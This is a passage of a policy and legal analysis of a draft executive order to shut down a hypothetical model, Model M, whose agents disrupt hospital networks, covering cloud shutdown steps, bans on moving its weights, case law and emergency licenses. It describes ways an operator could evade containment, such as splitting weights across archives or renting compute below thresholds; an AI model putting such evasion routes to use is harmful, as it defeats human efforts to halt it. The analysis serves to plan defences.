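Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, call shutdown relatively straightforward when an AI system is confined to data centers. O'Brien and colleagues recommend setting up a "phone line" between governments and compute providers in advance. If there isn't one, officials should at least have the number of Cloud C's duty engineer before the President signs. Cloud C then has five jobs:

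1. Engineers identify Operator F's accounts. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so O'Brien and colleagues expect that reporting each customer's usage would take no extra work. The main rental account will be obvious. Others may be in the names of Reseller R or of subsidiaries, and engineers can look for shared payment details and administrator addresses.
2. They disconnect the machines from the network. Agents that depend on those machines stop receiving answers, and nobody can copy the weights out. The machines are still on, so their working memory is intact and engineers can save a record of it if time allows.
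3. They revoke the passwords and digital keys that Operator F's staff and software use, and then stop the jobs. The order matters because software that manages large clusters often restarts a failed job automatically. If the keys still worked, Operator F's software could start Model M again on other machines.
4. They preserve disks and logs. One of the shutdown options O'Brien and colleagues describe is decommissioning, which can include destroying the model and its data. Section 4 forbids this by requiring preservation. The files still belong to Operator F, investigators need them as evidence, and the hospitals may need a working copy of the model.
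5. Cloud C reports to the Treasury how many accelerators it stopped, on which accounts and at what time. It should also report any unusually large outgoing transfer in the preceding days, because that could mean another copy of the weights exists somewhere.

If a license allows part of the hospital service to continue, Cloud C should restart that part on separate machines with new credentials. If Operator F's original machines stayed on for the hospitals, the agents would still be able to use them.

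### Providers that don't know whom they serve

OFAC can normally impose a civil penalty even on a company that did not know it was breaking the rules. That is reasonable for Cloud C, which will have received the order and a list of accounts, but it would be harsh on a provider that rents a few machines to a company secretly acting for Operator F. Smaller providers might respond by turning away all foreign customers.

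Section 4(d) therefore requires knowledge, or reason to know, unless the government has given notice about the account. It takes its treatment of high probability from export law, where awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A provider therefore can't escape liability by declining to ask. Under export rules, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign data center's inability or refusal to provide enough information about its customers is also a red flag that the exporter must resolve before proceeding.

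A provider should be liable for supplying Operator F if it accepted, without further questions, a three-month order for 1,500 accelerators from a company that had registered the week before and would not name its owners. It should not have to investigate a university laboratory's funding before renting the laboratory eight accelerators. O'Brien and colleagues suggest checking new users who rent more than 1,000 chips for three months, which would be a sensible starting point for the Treasury's guidance.

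The same standard applies to resellers of computing services, who often know the final customer better than the provider does. A reseller can't rely on the provider's checks, nor can the provider assume there is no problem because the reseller hasn't reported one.

Operator F could stay below the suggested figure by renting 900 accelerators from each of five providers. That would give it 4,500, more than it owns abroad. No single provider would see the total, so the Treasury should use its power to demand information and have providers report large new rentals by foreign customers while the emergency lasts.

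### The 4,000 accelerators abroad

Cloud C's shutdown removes 8,000 of Operator F's 12,000 accelerators, but the harm may fall by more or less than two thirds. Suppose the agents were using 3,000 accelerators and ordinary customers the other 9,000. If Operator F divides its remaining 4,000 in the same proportions, the agents drop to 1,000. If it gives the agents priority, they keep all 3,000 and the customers get 1,000. The shutdown is certain to reduce the agents' compute only if they were using more than 4,000 accelerators.

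The government of the country hosting the remaining machines could have them switched off much faster than any American sanction could. It might order the data center to disconnect them, or persuade Operator F to do so. The unclassified summary of the evidence would help, since a foreign minister will want to know how American officials connected Model M to the outages. It probably won't help if the country is hostile to the United States.

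Besides forbidding the American chipmaker to service the 4,000 accelerators, the President could arguably compel it to disable them, because the company is under American jurisdiction. But the chips would need a remote switch, and Barnett and colleagues rate built-in hardware controls as low in technological readiness, a grade they give only to tools without working prototypes. Such an order would also interfere with property in another country, whose government would object. The draft order would require chipmakers only to stop their support, which might weaken the machines over months.

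Officials also have to know where the machines are. Barnett and colleagues consider it technically easy to track chip shipments through manufacturers and distributors, but they give location tracking built into the chips a low readiness rating. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Nvidia announced it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips.

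Operator F will also look for new compute. The power in section 2(b)(ii) to designate its foreign suppliers is a form of secondary sanctions, which penalize foreigners for dealing with the main target even when no American is involved. The order could also let the Treasury restrict the American accounts of foreign banks that process Operator F's payments, a measure President Biden adopted against Russia in December 2023. Many banks would drop Operator F rather than lose access to dollars. But the Treasury first has to find the supplier and warn it, so secondary sanctions help mainly against replacement compute in the following days and weeks. They do little about machines Operator F already owns and can power without outside help.

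### The November 2026 rule on remotely rented chips

In November 2026 the US government restricted rented compute in other countries by a different route. BIS (2026) released an interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips, which it said was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. BIS filed the rule for public inspection on November 16. The rule took effect on November 19, with comments open until January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

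The rule addresses a gap in earlier controls. Companies based in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but they apparently could rent time on them in countries such as Malaysia. A 2023 rule barred exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China but did not specify whether renting out computing time counted, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

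Under the new section 744.24 of the export regulations, a supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center abroad if it knows the data center will provide large amounts of compute to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. "Large" means more than 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of computing power. TechCrunch put this at about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If Operator F's 4,000 accelerators abroad were of that type, they would total about 64 million TPP, more than five times the threshold.

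Several features would help against an operator looking for replacement compute:

- The rule covers chips that are already abroad. If a data center starts using them for a restricted customer above the threshold, the change of use requires a license, even if the data center's operator had no part in importing them.
- Data centers that share resources and workloads as a unified whole count as one. A supplier therefore can't avoid the threshold by dividing a rental among linked sites.
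- American companies that run data centers abroad get no exemption, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).
- Hardware shipments to some likely locations now need a license regardless of how the recipient will use them. The countries are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for certain recipients linked to the United States. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies.

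But the rule could not replace section 4 of the draft order. It would not apply to Operator F if the company and its parent were based in France or Canada. It also controls exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not appear to cover accelerators that have never left Cloud C's American data centers. And data centers that already serve restricted companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license to continue doing so.

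The rule rests on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the Act's reach is uncertain. The rule also departs from BIS's earlier advice on cloud services. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers, and that the bill has not become law. The government's best defense is probably that the license requirement attaches to the chips, which are plainly subject to export controls. That argument is convincing for a new shipment but less so for a data center that only changes its customers.

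BIS also says the ban on serving Chinese companies in this way dates from 2023. National Law Review mocks this as a retroactive prohibition, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments significant but contestable.

IEEPA is a simpler legal basis for section 4(a). Cloud C's contract with Operator F is a dealing in property in which a foreign party has an interest, whether or not anything crosses a border. The draft order should not cite the interim rule or the 2018 Act, because that would needlessly bring their uncertainties into the case.

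Commerce can still enforce the rule alongside the draft order if Operator F is based in one of the restricted countries. A Malaysian data center that rented it 1,000 H100s would then risk both designation by the Treasury and an export violation. Commerce could also put the data center on its Entity List, which restricts a company's access to American technology. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce listed the Singapore-based data center company Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on November 23. Lawmakers were also considering adding language from the AI OVERWATCH Act to the annual defense bill, including a permanent ban on accessing the most advanced chips remotely from China. That would give the government clearer authority over Chinese customers, but it would not apply to Operator F if it were Canadian.

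## At signature: barring transfers of the model's weights

Section 4 of the draft order shuts down the machines at Cloud C, but three copies of Model M's weights still exist. Operator F has one abroad, Cloud C has one on its disks, and Reseller R has the third. Anyone who obtains a copy can run the model on other machines, so section 5 covers the copies themselves.

> **Sec. 5. Weights.** (a) This section covers every copy of the weights of Model M in which a designated person has an interest, including an interest under a license or through ownership of the company that holds the copy.
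>
> (b) No US person may do any of the following with such a copy:
>
> (i) send it to anyone, in the United States or abroad;
>
> (ii) receive it;
>
> (iii) host it, by storing it for someone else or offering it for download;
>
> (iv) copy it;
>
> (v) adapt it, by retraining it, compressing it or merging it with another model; or
>
> (vi) run it.
>
> (c) I direct and compel every US person who holds such a copy to stop running it and seal it within 2 hours of receiving this order, and to report to the Secretary of the Treasury, within 24 hours, where the copy is and who has received one. To seal a copy is to store it encrypted on equipment with no network connection.
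>
> (d) Despite subsection (b) and section 3(a), a holder may:
>
> (i) make and move whatever copies the sealing requires;
>
> (ii) deliver a copy to an evaluator that the Secretary of Commerce names in writing; and
>
> (iii) delete a copy after the Secretary of the Treasury confirms in writing that a sealed copy exists elsewhere.
>
> (e) This section does not cover a copy that came from a release to the general public before this order.
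>
> (f) Each paragraph of subsection (b) is a separate prohibition. If a court suspends one, the others remain in force.
>
> (g) This section applies except as a license permits.

A ban on "transfers" alone would be shorter, but it would let Reseller R run the weights for the agents without transferring them to anyone. The ban on copying also covers the backups that storage systems often make automatically, so a holder has to turn that feature off.

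Without the permissions in subsection (d), a holder might need a license to move or delete a frozen file. Deletion requires written confirmation because it is irreversible, but a small company with no secure storage may be safer deleting its copy than guarding it.

Cloud C can seal whole disks without knowing which files contain the weights. Once the evaluator has a copy of the weights, it can compute a digital fingerprint, a short code derived from the file, and other companies can search their storage for a match. The search finds only exact copies, because changing a single number in the weights changes the fingerprint.

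### Closed weights as property

IEEPA's main power applies only to property, and one federal appeals court has held that some software is not property. The case was about Tornado Cash, a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that pools users' cryptocurrency deposits so that outsiders can't trace the withdrawals. OFAC sanctioned it in 2022 because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money, and six users sued.

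In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Judge Willett (2024) held for the Fifth Circuit that OFAC could not block at least 20 of Tornado Cash's programs. IEEPA does not define property, so the court used the ordinary meaning, something a person can own. Owners can usually exclude others. But in 2020, in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, the developers had permanently given up their power to change or remove those programs, so nobody could stop anyone else from using them. North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money despite the sanctions. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025.

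The government had also argued that the programs were contracts, which OFAC's rules count as property. The trial judge had agreed and compared them to a vending machine. Willett replied that a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it. He also rejected the argument that the programs were services, because they were tools that people use to provide a service.

Closed weights pass this test easily. Operator F decides who gets a copy, charges for access and can alter or delete the copies it holds, so Model M has an owner. It doesn't matter that weights are intangible, because the court accepted that people can own patents and copyrights. Because Operator F owns 60% of Reseller R, the blocking also covers the copy at Reseller R.

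Treating weights as property does not take them outside the exemption for informational materials, because the exemption covers reels of film, which are also property.

### Information or a tool

In 2020, courts relied on IEEPA's exemption for informational materials to block the Commerce Department's list of banned TikTok transactions. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* calls it uncertain whether sending weights overseas would fall under one of IEEPA's exemptions, and no court appears to have decided the question.

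Operator F would first argue from the statute's wording. The statute protects "any information", whatever the medium, and a weights file is a long list of numbers that travels over a network. The statute's examples include CD ROMs, which can hold programs. Congress also excluded from this protection certain exports that older export-control law restricted. One of those older provisions, reproduced in Justia's *Foreign policy controls* (2016), let the President restrict exports of "any goods, technology, or other information". Congress would have had little reason to exclude technical exports if the exemption covered only books and films.

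The government would reply that weights are a product that does a job, like other software, while the statute's examples are things people read, watch or listen to. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* makes a similar argument about free speech, saying that weights tell a computer what to do and people cannot read them. That argument is too simple, because nobody can read a compact disk without a machine either. Comparing what the machines produce is more convincing. A disk player produces the same song every time, while Model M computes a new answer from the user's input. In this crisis, some of those answers are commands that disrupt hospital networks.

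The closest precedent is *United States v. Amirnazmi* (Scirica, 2011), which concerned software for planning chemical plants. Ali Amirnazmi, an engineer, licensed his ChemPlan program to Iran's state petrochemical company for $64,000 in 1997 and signed a new license for $270,000 in 2008. ChemPlan combined a database of chemical processes with a planning tool that let users change the inputs to see what a project would cost. A jury convicted him of violating IEEPA, among other crimes, and the Third Circuit upheld the convictions and a four-year prison sentence. According to the blog post *Court Upholds Iranian Trade Sanctions* (2011), the court held that the exemption did not protect this "dynamic" tool. Model M's weights are similarly mixed, since they both store facts and compute answers.

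### Finished and unfinished works

The Third Circuit accepted OFAC's rule, mentioned earlier with the TikTok cases, that the exemption does not cover works not yet created. The rule also excludes the "substantive or artistic alteration or enhancement" of existing material. Importing a finished foreign film is therefore exempt, while paying a sanctioned studio to make a new one or re-edit an old one is not.

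The rule does not exclude Model M's existing weights, because they are finished, but it would exclude a retrained version as an alteration. Operator F could also argue that Model M differs from ChemPlan. The Iranian company bought a ChemPlan subscription and later paid $18,000 for an update, so Amirnazmi was partly selling future work, while Reseller R's copy works without updates.

The precedent is also weaker than it was. The Third Circuit approved OFAC's rule as a "permissible construction" of the statute when judges still deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that deference in 2024, and Willett noted in the Tornado Cash case that a merely permissible reading "is not enough". Older rulings that relied on deference remain precedents, so federal trial judges in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware would still follow this one. Elsewhere, the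 government would have to persuade the judge that OFAC's rule is the best reading of the statute.

The government probably has the better argument on closed weights, but it could easily lose on a finished file that crosses a border. That risk varies among the six prohibited acts.

| Act | Words in section 1702 that cover it | Example | Risk from the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send | "transfer", "exportation" | Reseller R sends its copy to a buyer in another country | High, because a finished file leaves the country; low if the buyer is American |
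| Receive | "acquisition", "importation" | An American company downloads a new copy from Operator F | High, for the same reason in reverse |
| Host | "holding" | A second cloud provider stores Reseller R's copy | Low, unless people abroad can download it |
| Copy | "exercising any right, power, or privilege" | An employee duplicates the weights onto a portable drive | Low while the drive stays in the country |
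| Adapt | "exercising any right, power, or privilege" | Reseller R retrains the model to remove its safeguards | Low, because OFAC's rule excludes alterations |
| Run | "use" | Reseller R runs the model for the agents | Low for American users, higher if the answers go abroad |

The last four acts are safer to ban because they can take place entirely inside the United States, and the exemption protects imports and exports. Some risk remains because the judges in the TikTok cases read "indirectly" broadly. Under subsection (f), the ban on running Reseller R's copy could survive even if a judge suspended the ban on sending it abroad.

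### The exception for controlled exports

The exemption does not protect exports that are "otherwise controlled for export" under 50 U.S.C. 4604, which covered national security controls, or section 4605, which covered foreign policy controls, if those controls promote nonproliferation or antiterrorism policy. Commerce could therefore try to remove Model M's weights from the exemption by adding them to its export control list the same night.

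But Congress repealed both sections, 4604 and 4605, on August 13, 2018, according to the U.S. Code. The Export Control Reform Act replaced them, but Congress left the old references in IEEPA. Operator F would argue that nobody can control an export under a repealed section, so the exception no longer covers anything. The government would argue that Congress merely replaced one export-control system with another and did not intend to exempt controlled technical data.

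The government's reading better fits what Congress was doing. A strict judge might still leave it to Congress to fix the statute, as Judge Willett did in the Tornado Cash case, where he wrote that "mending a statute's blind spots" was not the court's job.

Even if a judge accepted the government's reading, two problems would remain. The exception covers only exports, so it would help the government stop Reseller R from sending its copy abroad, but not stop an American company from receiving one from Operator F. The 2018 Act also bars Commerce from using it to control exports that section 1702(b) of IEEPA protects. Operator F could then argue that weights are informational materials, so the 2018 Act gives no power to control them, and they are therefore not "otherwise controlled" and stay exempt. Both this argument and the government's claim that listing the weights takes them outside the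 exemption are circular.

### The control list in late 2026

The only general export control on AI weights dates from the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which also covered advanced chips. The rule created category 4E091 for the "parameters", or weights, of advanced AI models (Faegre Drinker, 2025). The category covers models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. BIS described it as a control on certain "closed-weight" models, meaning models whose developers have not published the weights.

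On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, Commerce announced that it would not enforce it and planned to rescind it. On May 12, 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect and that Commerce had not taken the steps needed to rescind it. GAO also concluded that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury says that companies have to make risk-based decisions about compliance.

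As of that decision, large closed models were on the control list under a rule that nobody enforced. Officials should check whether Commerce has since rescinded the rule. The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models cannot be used instead, because Commerce withdrew them on June 30.

Open weights, which their developers have published for anyone to download, are not on the list. The 2025 category covers only closed models, and the export regulations generally do not apply to published software.

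For the two copies in the United States, it makes little difference where Operator F trained Model M, because export rules cover goods and software in the country whatever their origin. For copies abroad, the 2025 rule's provision on foreign-made weights, which ETO's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* reproduces, applied only to weights from certain facilities outside the United States.

Pairing the order with an export control is still worthwhile, at least for Reseller R. Commerce could send the reseller a letter on the first night requiring a license to export the weights. If a judge suspended the IEEPA ban on sending them abroad, the letter might still keep Reseller R's copy in the country. The letter should not rely on category 4E091 alone, because Reseller R would point out that the government had told everyone to ignore that category. As with section 4, the order itself should not cite the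 export rules.

### Three known copies

In the main scenario, officials know who holds each copy, and section 5 deals with two of the three.

Reseller R's copy is the most urgent because it may be running for the agents. The order gives Reseller R two hours to seal it, but at the speed assumed earlier, an employee could send the weights abroad in about 13 minutes. The instructions accompanying the order should therefore tell Reseller R to disconnect the machines from the network first, as Cloud C does. Its staff can then write the weights to encrypted drives and give one to a courier for the evaluator. They also have to list everyone who has received a copy, and that list may be the first evidence of a fourth copy.

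Cloud C has already disconnected Operator F's machines and preserved the disks under section 4. Cloud providers often let departing customers retrieve their data, so Operator F could ask for its files, including the weights, the next morning. Section 5 bars Cloud C from sending them. Cloud C must also keep the weights offline after the investigators have finished with the logs.

Section 5 cannot secure Operator F's own copy of the weights, which is abroad with the 4,000 accelerators, so Operator F can still send that copy to a cloud company in another country. It can't lawfully send a new copy to an American company, because nobody in the United States may receive, host or run one.

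The clause can still work in this version. Only two companies have to act. Both are under American jurisdiction and risk penalties if they refuse. Operator F's interest in the copies is clear. Most of the required steps happen inside the United States, so even if a judge rejected the government's view of imports and exports, Reseller R's copy could stay out of service.

### Thousands of downloads

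Suppose instead that Operator F published the weights a month before the crisis, and that 5,000 people, including 2,000 in the United States, downloaded them. The agents' builders now have their own copies and no longer need Operator F's permission to use the model.

The Tornado Cash ruling seems to fit this case, because the developer has permanently given up control. Sanctions on Operator F would leave every downloaded copy running, much as the blockchain programs kept running after OFAC listed them. A downloader could also sue in Texas, where the ruling is binding.

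But individual copies are different. Nobody could remove a Tornado Cash program from the blockchain, whereas a downloaded copy of Model M is on a disk whose owner can delete the copy, change it or keep others from using it. The copy is therefore probably property under the court's test. Whether Operator F still has an interest in it is a harder question, which the court did not need to decide for Tornado Cash.

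Operator F might have kept a copyright or attached license terms to the release, and the government could argue that either one counts as "any interest". But whether copyright protects weights at all is unsettled, and the argument is too broad. A French novelist usually keeps the copyright in a book after an American buys a copy, so by the same reasoning every imported novel would contain a foreign interest. The informational-materials exemption protects the novel anyway, and published weights resemble a novel much more than closed weights do. First Amendment claims would also be stronger for published weights than for closed ones, and the exception for controlled exports would not help the government because published software is generally outside the export rules.

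Even if every judge agreed with the government, the clause would do little. If 95% of the American downloaders deleted their copies, 100 copies would remain in the United States and 3,000 abroad, and the agents' builders need only one. Barnett and colleagues write that preventing the use of a powerful model becomes very difficult once its weights are public, and they are unsure whether anyone could shut down a system that had spread across personal computers. They suggest research into options that include switching off parts of the electrical grid, but this would cut power to the hospitals the order is supposed to protect.

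Subsection (e) therefore excludes copies from an earlier public release. Without this exclusion, a student who had forgotten an old download could face a civil penalty of up to $377,700, with almost no benefit to the government. The exclusion applies only to releases before the order, because otherwise Operator F could publish the weights the next day and free every American holder from section 5. Operator F could still publish them from abroad, but an American who then downloaded a copy would violate the order, and the case would test the exemption where it is strongest.

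Some parts of the order would still help after a public release:

- Section 3 bars services to Operator F, so an American website that hosts models would have to close the company's account and remove its download page. Copies that other users had uploaded could stay.
- A large model needs expensive hardware. If one running copy of Model M takes 16 accelerators, most downloaders would have to rent them. Section 4 cuts off the rental only if the customer is designated or is acting for someone who is.
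- The Treasury could designate foreigners who run the model for others and ignore a written notice about the attacks. An American attacker would be a matter for ordinary criminal law.

Barnett and colleagues also mention models that run only on specified hardware, so that a stolen or leaked copy would be useless on other hardware. They give this technology their lowest readiness rating. The government's best chance to control Model M's weights is before Operator F publishes them.

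## The first days to the first year: licenses, wind-down and lifting the order

Sections 3 to 5 of the draft order prohibit more than the government wants to stop. They bar a security researcher from telling Operator F about a flaw in Model M, because that counts as supplying a service, and they bar a hospital from paying its last bill to Operator F, because the company is blocked. The Treasury permits such dealings through licenses, and it has to publish the first ones at the same time as the order.

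### How licenses work

A company that relies on a general license decides for itself whether its transaction qualifies, and keeps records in case OFAC asks. A transaction outside the license is a violation even if the company misread the terms in good faith, so the wording should be short enough for someone without legal training, such as a hospital administrator on a night shift, to follow.

An application for a specific license names the parties, the property and the purpose, and OFAC can grant it, refuse it or attach conditions. Specific licenses suit unusual cases that officials want to check, but they usually take weeks, which is too long when patients are at risk. For the first three days, the Treasury should have an officer on duty who can decide emergency applications within hours.

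OFAC also publishes guidance on how it reads an order or a license, mostly as answers to frequently asked questions on its website. Officials can post this guidance within the hour. On the first night, they could use it to tell a nurse that she may read a summary Model M wrote the day before, and to tell a hospital that it needs no license to switch to another company's model.

### Huawei in 2019 and Rusal in 2018

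Commerce put Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, on its Entity List on May 16, 2019. Four days later it issued a license for companies that still had to deal with Huawei. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Temporary General License* (2019) permitted four activities for 90 days:

- maintaining networks that were already running, including software updates, under contracts signed by May 16
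- supporting and updating Huawei phones that were already on the market
- telling Huawei about security flaws in its products
- working with Huawei in international bodies on standards for 5G mobile networks

Before shipping, an exporter had to certify in writing that the shipment met the license's terms. Lerude quotes Wilbur Ross, then Commerce Secretary, as saying the license gave operators "time to make other arrangements". Operators needed more than 90 days. A trade association told Commerce that up to a quarter of rural carriers used Huawei equipment, and Congress did not authorize $1 billion to replace such equipment until February 2020. Commerce extended the license five times, so it ran for almost 15 months.

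The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) explains why Commerce let the license expire. Of the 25 comments, 13 came from companies and trade associations, which all supported the license. The other 12 came from individuals or anonymous writers, who wanted it to end immediately. Commerce agreed with the companies that repeated short extensions were a burden, but it made permanent only the permission to share information about security flaws.

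Rusal, a Russian company, was the world's second-largest aluminum producer when OFAC blocked it on April 6, 2018. OFAC was targeting the businessman Oleg Deripaska, who owned about 70% of Rusal's parent company, En+. The same day, OFAC issued a license that gave Americans until June 5 to end their dealings with Rusal, according to Freehill's *OFAC Announces Intention to Remove Rusal from SDN List*. U.S. Treasury (2018) later wrote to Congress that aluminum prices soared in the following weeks. Without licenses, Rusal subsidiaries in the United States, Ireland, Sweden, Jamaica and Guinea would have faced imminent closure.

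OFAC responded on April 23 with General License 14, which allowed the "maintenance or wind down" of existing business for another six months. OFAC's *Publication of Ukraine-Related Web General License 14 and Subsequent Iterations* (2021) reproduces the license and its five extensions. U.S. Treasury (2018) said in November that it was extending the licenses because it was still reviewing proposals to change who controlled the companies.

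| | Huawei | Rusal |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction begins | May 16, 2019 | April 6, 2018 |
| First license | May 20, to August 19, 2019 | April 6, to June 5, 2018 |
| Later end dates | November 18, 2019; February 16, April 1, May 15 and August 13, 2020 | October 23, November 12 and December 12, 2018; January 7, 21 and 28, 2019 |
| How it ended | Commerce let the license expire | OFAC lifted the sanctions on January 27, 2019 |

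Rusal had a reason to keep negotiating because each extension was short and depended on progress toward a settlement. But a rural carrier that had seen Commerce extend the Huawei license four times had reason to expect a fifth extension, and so less reason to hurry.

### No wind-down for the model, 30 days for its customers

Each license let the sanctioned company's products keep working. That was tolerable because Rusal's smelters were not the threat, and the government feared what Huawei's equipment might be used for later. Model M, however, is doing harm whenever the agents can use it.

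If the Treasury copied License 14 and gave everyone 30 days, the license would cancel section 4 of the order. Cloud C's rental contract existed before the order, so Cloud C could lawfully keep all 8,000 accelerators running. If the agents were using 3,000 of them, they would get another 2.16 million accelerator-hours. Operator F would also have a month to find replacement compute abroad and send the weights there.

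Giving customers no time to disconnect would cause a different kind of harm. A hospital's software might keep sending requests to Model M automatically, which section 3(c) forbids. The hospital's technicians could not ask Operator F's support desk how to disconnect the software safely, and they could not retrieve patient records from Operator F's storage. To avoid a penalty, the hospital might shut off every connected system in the middle of a shift.

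The draft licenses therefore allow no wind-down for running Model M, which Cloud C and Reseller R must stop within the two hours the order gives them. The licenses do allow 30 days to end commercial ties with Operator F. This is less than a third of the time Kaspersky's customers had, because Operator F could use a longer period to move money and customers out of reach.

This still takes Model M away from the 40 hospitals on the first night. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical incident in which a developer exempts preapproved emergency services and energy companies from a restriction. That developer knows who its customers are and only limits how many requests each can send per hour, but Cloud C has to shut down whole machines without knowing whom each one serves. They also recommend that developers define fallback options for customers in advance, and the third license below supplies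 one for hospitals that have none.

### Licenses for the first 72 hours

Seven general licenses take effect with the order. They share one set of terms:

> No license permits anyone to run Model M, except for testing under License 2. No license permits anyone to pay Operator F, except into a blocked account. Every user of a license shall keep records of what it did and give them to the Treasury on request. Under License 1 (shutdown and containment), anyone may do the work needed to stop Model M and keep it stopped, and may take technical advice from Operator F's staff for this purpose. Operator F's staff may not connect to the machines or hold passwords for them. License 1 expires after 14 days.

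Operator F could abuse License 1 by sending an engineer who offers to help and then copies the weights or leaves a hidden way back in. The engineer may therefore only advise, and Cloud C's staff must type the commands. This is slower, but Cloud C can disconnect the machines from the network without advice, so the delay affects only the work after disconnection.

> **License 2. Forensic and defensive research.** Anyone may study the attacks, share logs, and report security flaws to Operator F or to the organizations under attack. An evaluator named by the Secretary of Commerce may run Model M for testing on machines with no network connection. This license lasts as long as the order.

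The first sentence follows the Huawei license. It has no end date because Commerce found that this was the one permission worth keeping after the others expired. The second sentence fills a gap in the draft order, since section 5 lets a holder deliver the weights to an evaluator but forbids the evaluator to run them. Because a company might call itself a research laboratory to obtain the weights or to train a rival model on Model M's answers, this license reserves the model for evaluators on Commerce's list. It leaves the logs open to everyone because the hospitals' own security teams need them.

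> **License 3. Fallback.** For 72 hours after signature, Cloud C may run Operator F's previous model for the hospitals, utilities and emergency services on the Treasury's list. Cloud C shall use separate machines and new passwords, and shall disable any function that lets the model act on other computers. During the same period, customers may keep software that sends requests to Model M connected while they switch to manual work or another product.

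Section 5 does not cover the older model, because it is not a version of Model M. But it is still Operator F's blocked property, so Cloud C needs permission to run it. Setting it up will take hours, so every hospital will have to work by hand at first. Some may find that the older model cannot do the job or that Cloud C has no copy of it.

Customers with no urgent need will ask to join the list, and the agents' builders may try to get in through a hospital's account. The ban on acting on other computers limits what the builders could do with that access. The 72-hour limit is a judgment about how long hospital staff can cope with a makeshift arrangement. A general extension would repeat the Huawei pattern, so the Treasury should grant more time only by specific license, to a named hospital that shows when it will finish changing over.

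A specific license is also the way to handle the hardest case, a hospital that can show that its patients would be in immediate danger without Model M itself. The Treasury could let Cloud C run one isolated copy for that hospital, connected only to the hospital's own system, for 24 hours at a time. Officials should expect many requests and grant few, because each one granted adds a copy to guard.

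### Licenses for the first three months

> **License 4. Legal services.** Lawyers may advise and represent Operator F and Reseller R on this order and other questions of US law. Operator F shall pay them from money held outside the United States. Reseller R may use up to $200,000 of its blocked money without applying. Lawyers shall report their fees every three months. This license lasts as long as the order.

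Reseller R needs the allowance because all its money is probably in the United States. Without the allowance, it would need the government's permission to hire a lawyer to oppose the government. Operator F could disguise other payments as legal fees, but regular reports make that easier to notice, since a $5 million bill in the first week would stand out. The license does not cover lobbying or public relations.

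> **License 5. Wages and safety costs.** Reseller R may use its blocked money to pay employees at last month's rates and to pay for insurance, rent, electricity and the guarding of its copy of Model M. It may not pay bonuses or dividends. This license expires after 90 days.

The government has a practical interest in these wages because Reseller R's employees have to seal and guard the weights, and they will leave if they aren't paid. License 14 likewise let companies spend Rusal's blocked funds on maintenance. Reseller R might hire relatives or raise salaries to empty its accounts before the Treasury checks them, so this wage license fixes pay at the previous month's level. The 90 days are longer than the wind-down because Reseller R may still be negotiating its release when the wind-down ends.

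> **License 6. Data retrieval.** Cloud C and Reseller R may return to each customer the files it supplied and the answers it received, and their own staff shall make the copies. Neither company may return any weights, including those of a version of Model M adapted for that customer. This license expires after 30 days.

Someone could hide the weights by splitting them across customer archives. One terabyte of weights would fit in 20 archives of 50 gigabytes each, none of which would look unusual, and a fingerprint search would miss the pieces. Staff should open a sample of the files and hold back any encrypted archive until the customer unlocks it in their presence. This will delay the return of some hospitals' records, so Cloud C should return ordinary patient files first.

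> **License 7. Final wind-down.** A customer or supplier may end a contract with Operator F that was in effect before this order, settle what it owes, and move to another provider. This license does not permit new contracts, computing services or any sale of Operator F's shares. The Treasury must approve any provider that takes over a group of Operator F's customers. This license expires after 30 days, and its users shall report their transactions within 10 business days after it expires.

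The reporting deadline and the bans on share sales come from License 14. The words "computing services" keep Cloud C from treating its rental as a contract it may wind down slowly.

Unlike the Rusal arrangement, the draft license keeps payments to Operator F in blocked accounts, so that it can't spend the money on new accelerators. Under License 14, Americans no longer had to put money they owed Rusal into blocked accounts, as LexBlog reported, because the Treasury wanted the company to stay in business. Operator F might still demand large cancellation fees to increase the amount it receives when the order ends, so customers should pay only what their contracts already required. The approval rule for new providers responds to Kaspersky's transfer of its customers to another product.

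The licenses and the order's own deadlines produce this calendar:

| Time after signature | Model M | Dealings with Operator F |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Cloud C and Reseller R begin the shutdown | New business is illegal; all seven licenses are open |
| 2 hours | No copy runs at either company, except in a licensed test or emergency | Hospitals work by hand or with another product until the older model is ready |
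| 72 hours | Sealed copies stay sealed | The older model stops; the Treasury has sent its reasons to Operator F and Reseller R |
| 14 days | License 1 ends; further work on the machines needs a specific license | Customers continue to retrieve data and close accounts |
| 30 days | The evaluator continues testing | Data retrieval and wind-down end |
| About 44 days | No change | Users of License 7 have filed their reports |
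| 90 days | No change | License 5 ends unless the Treasury extends it |

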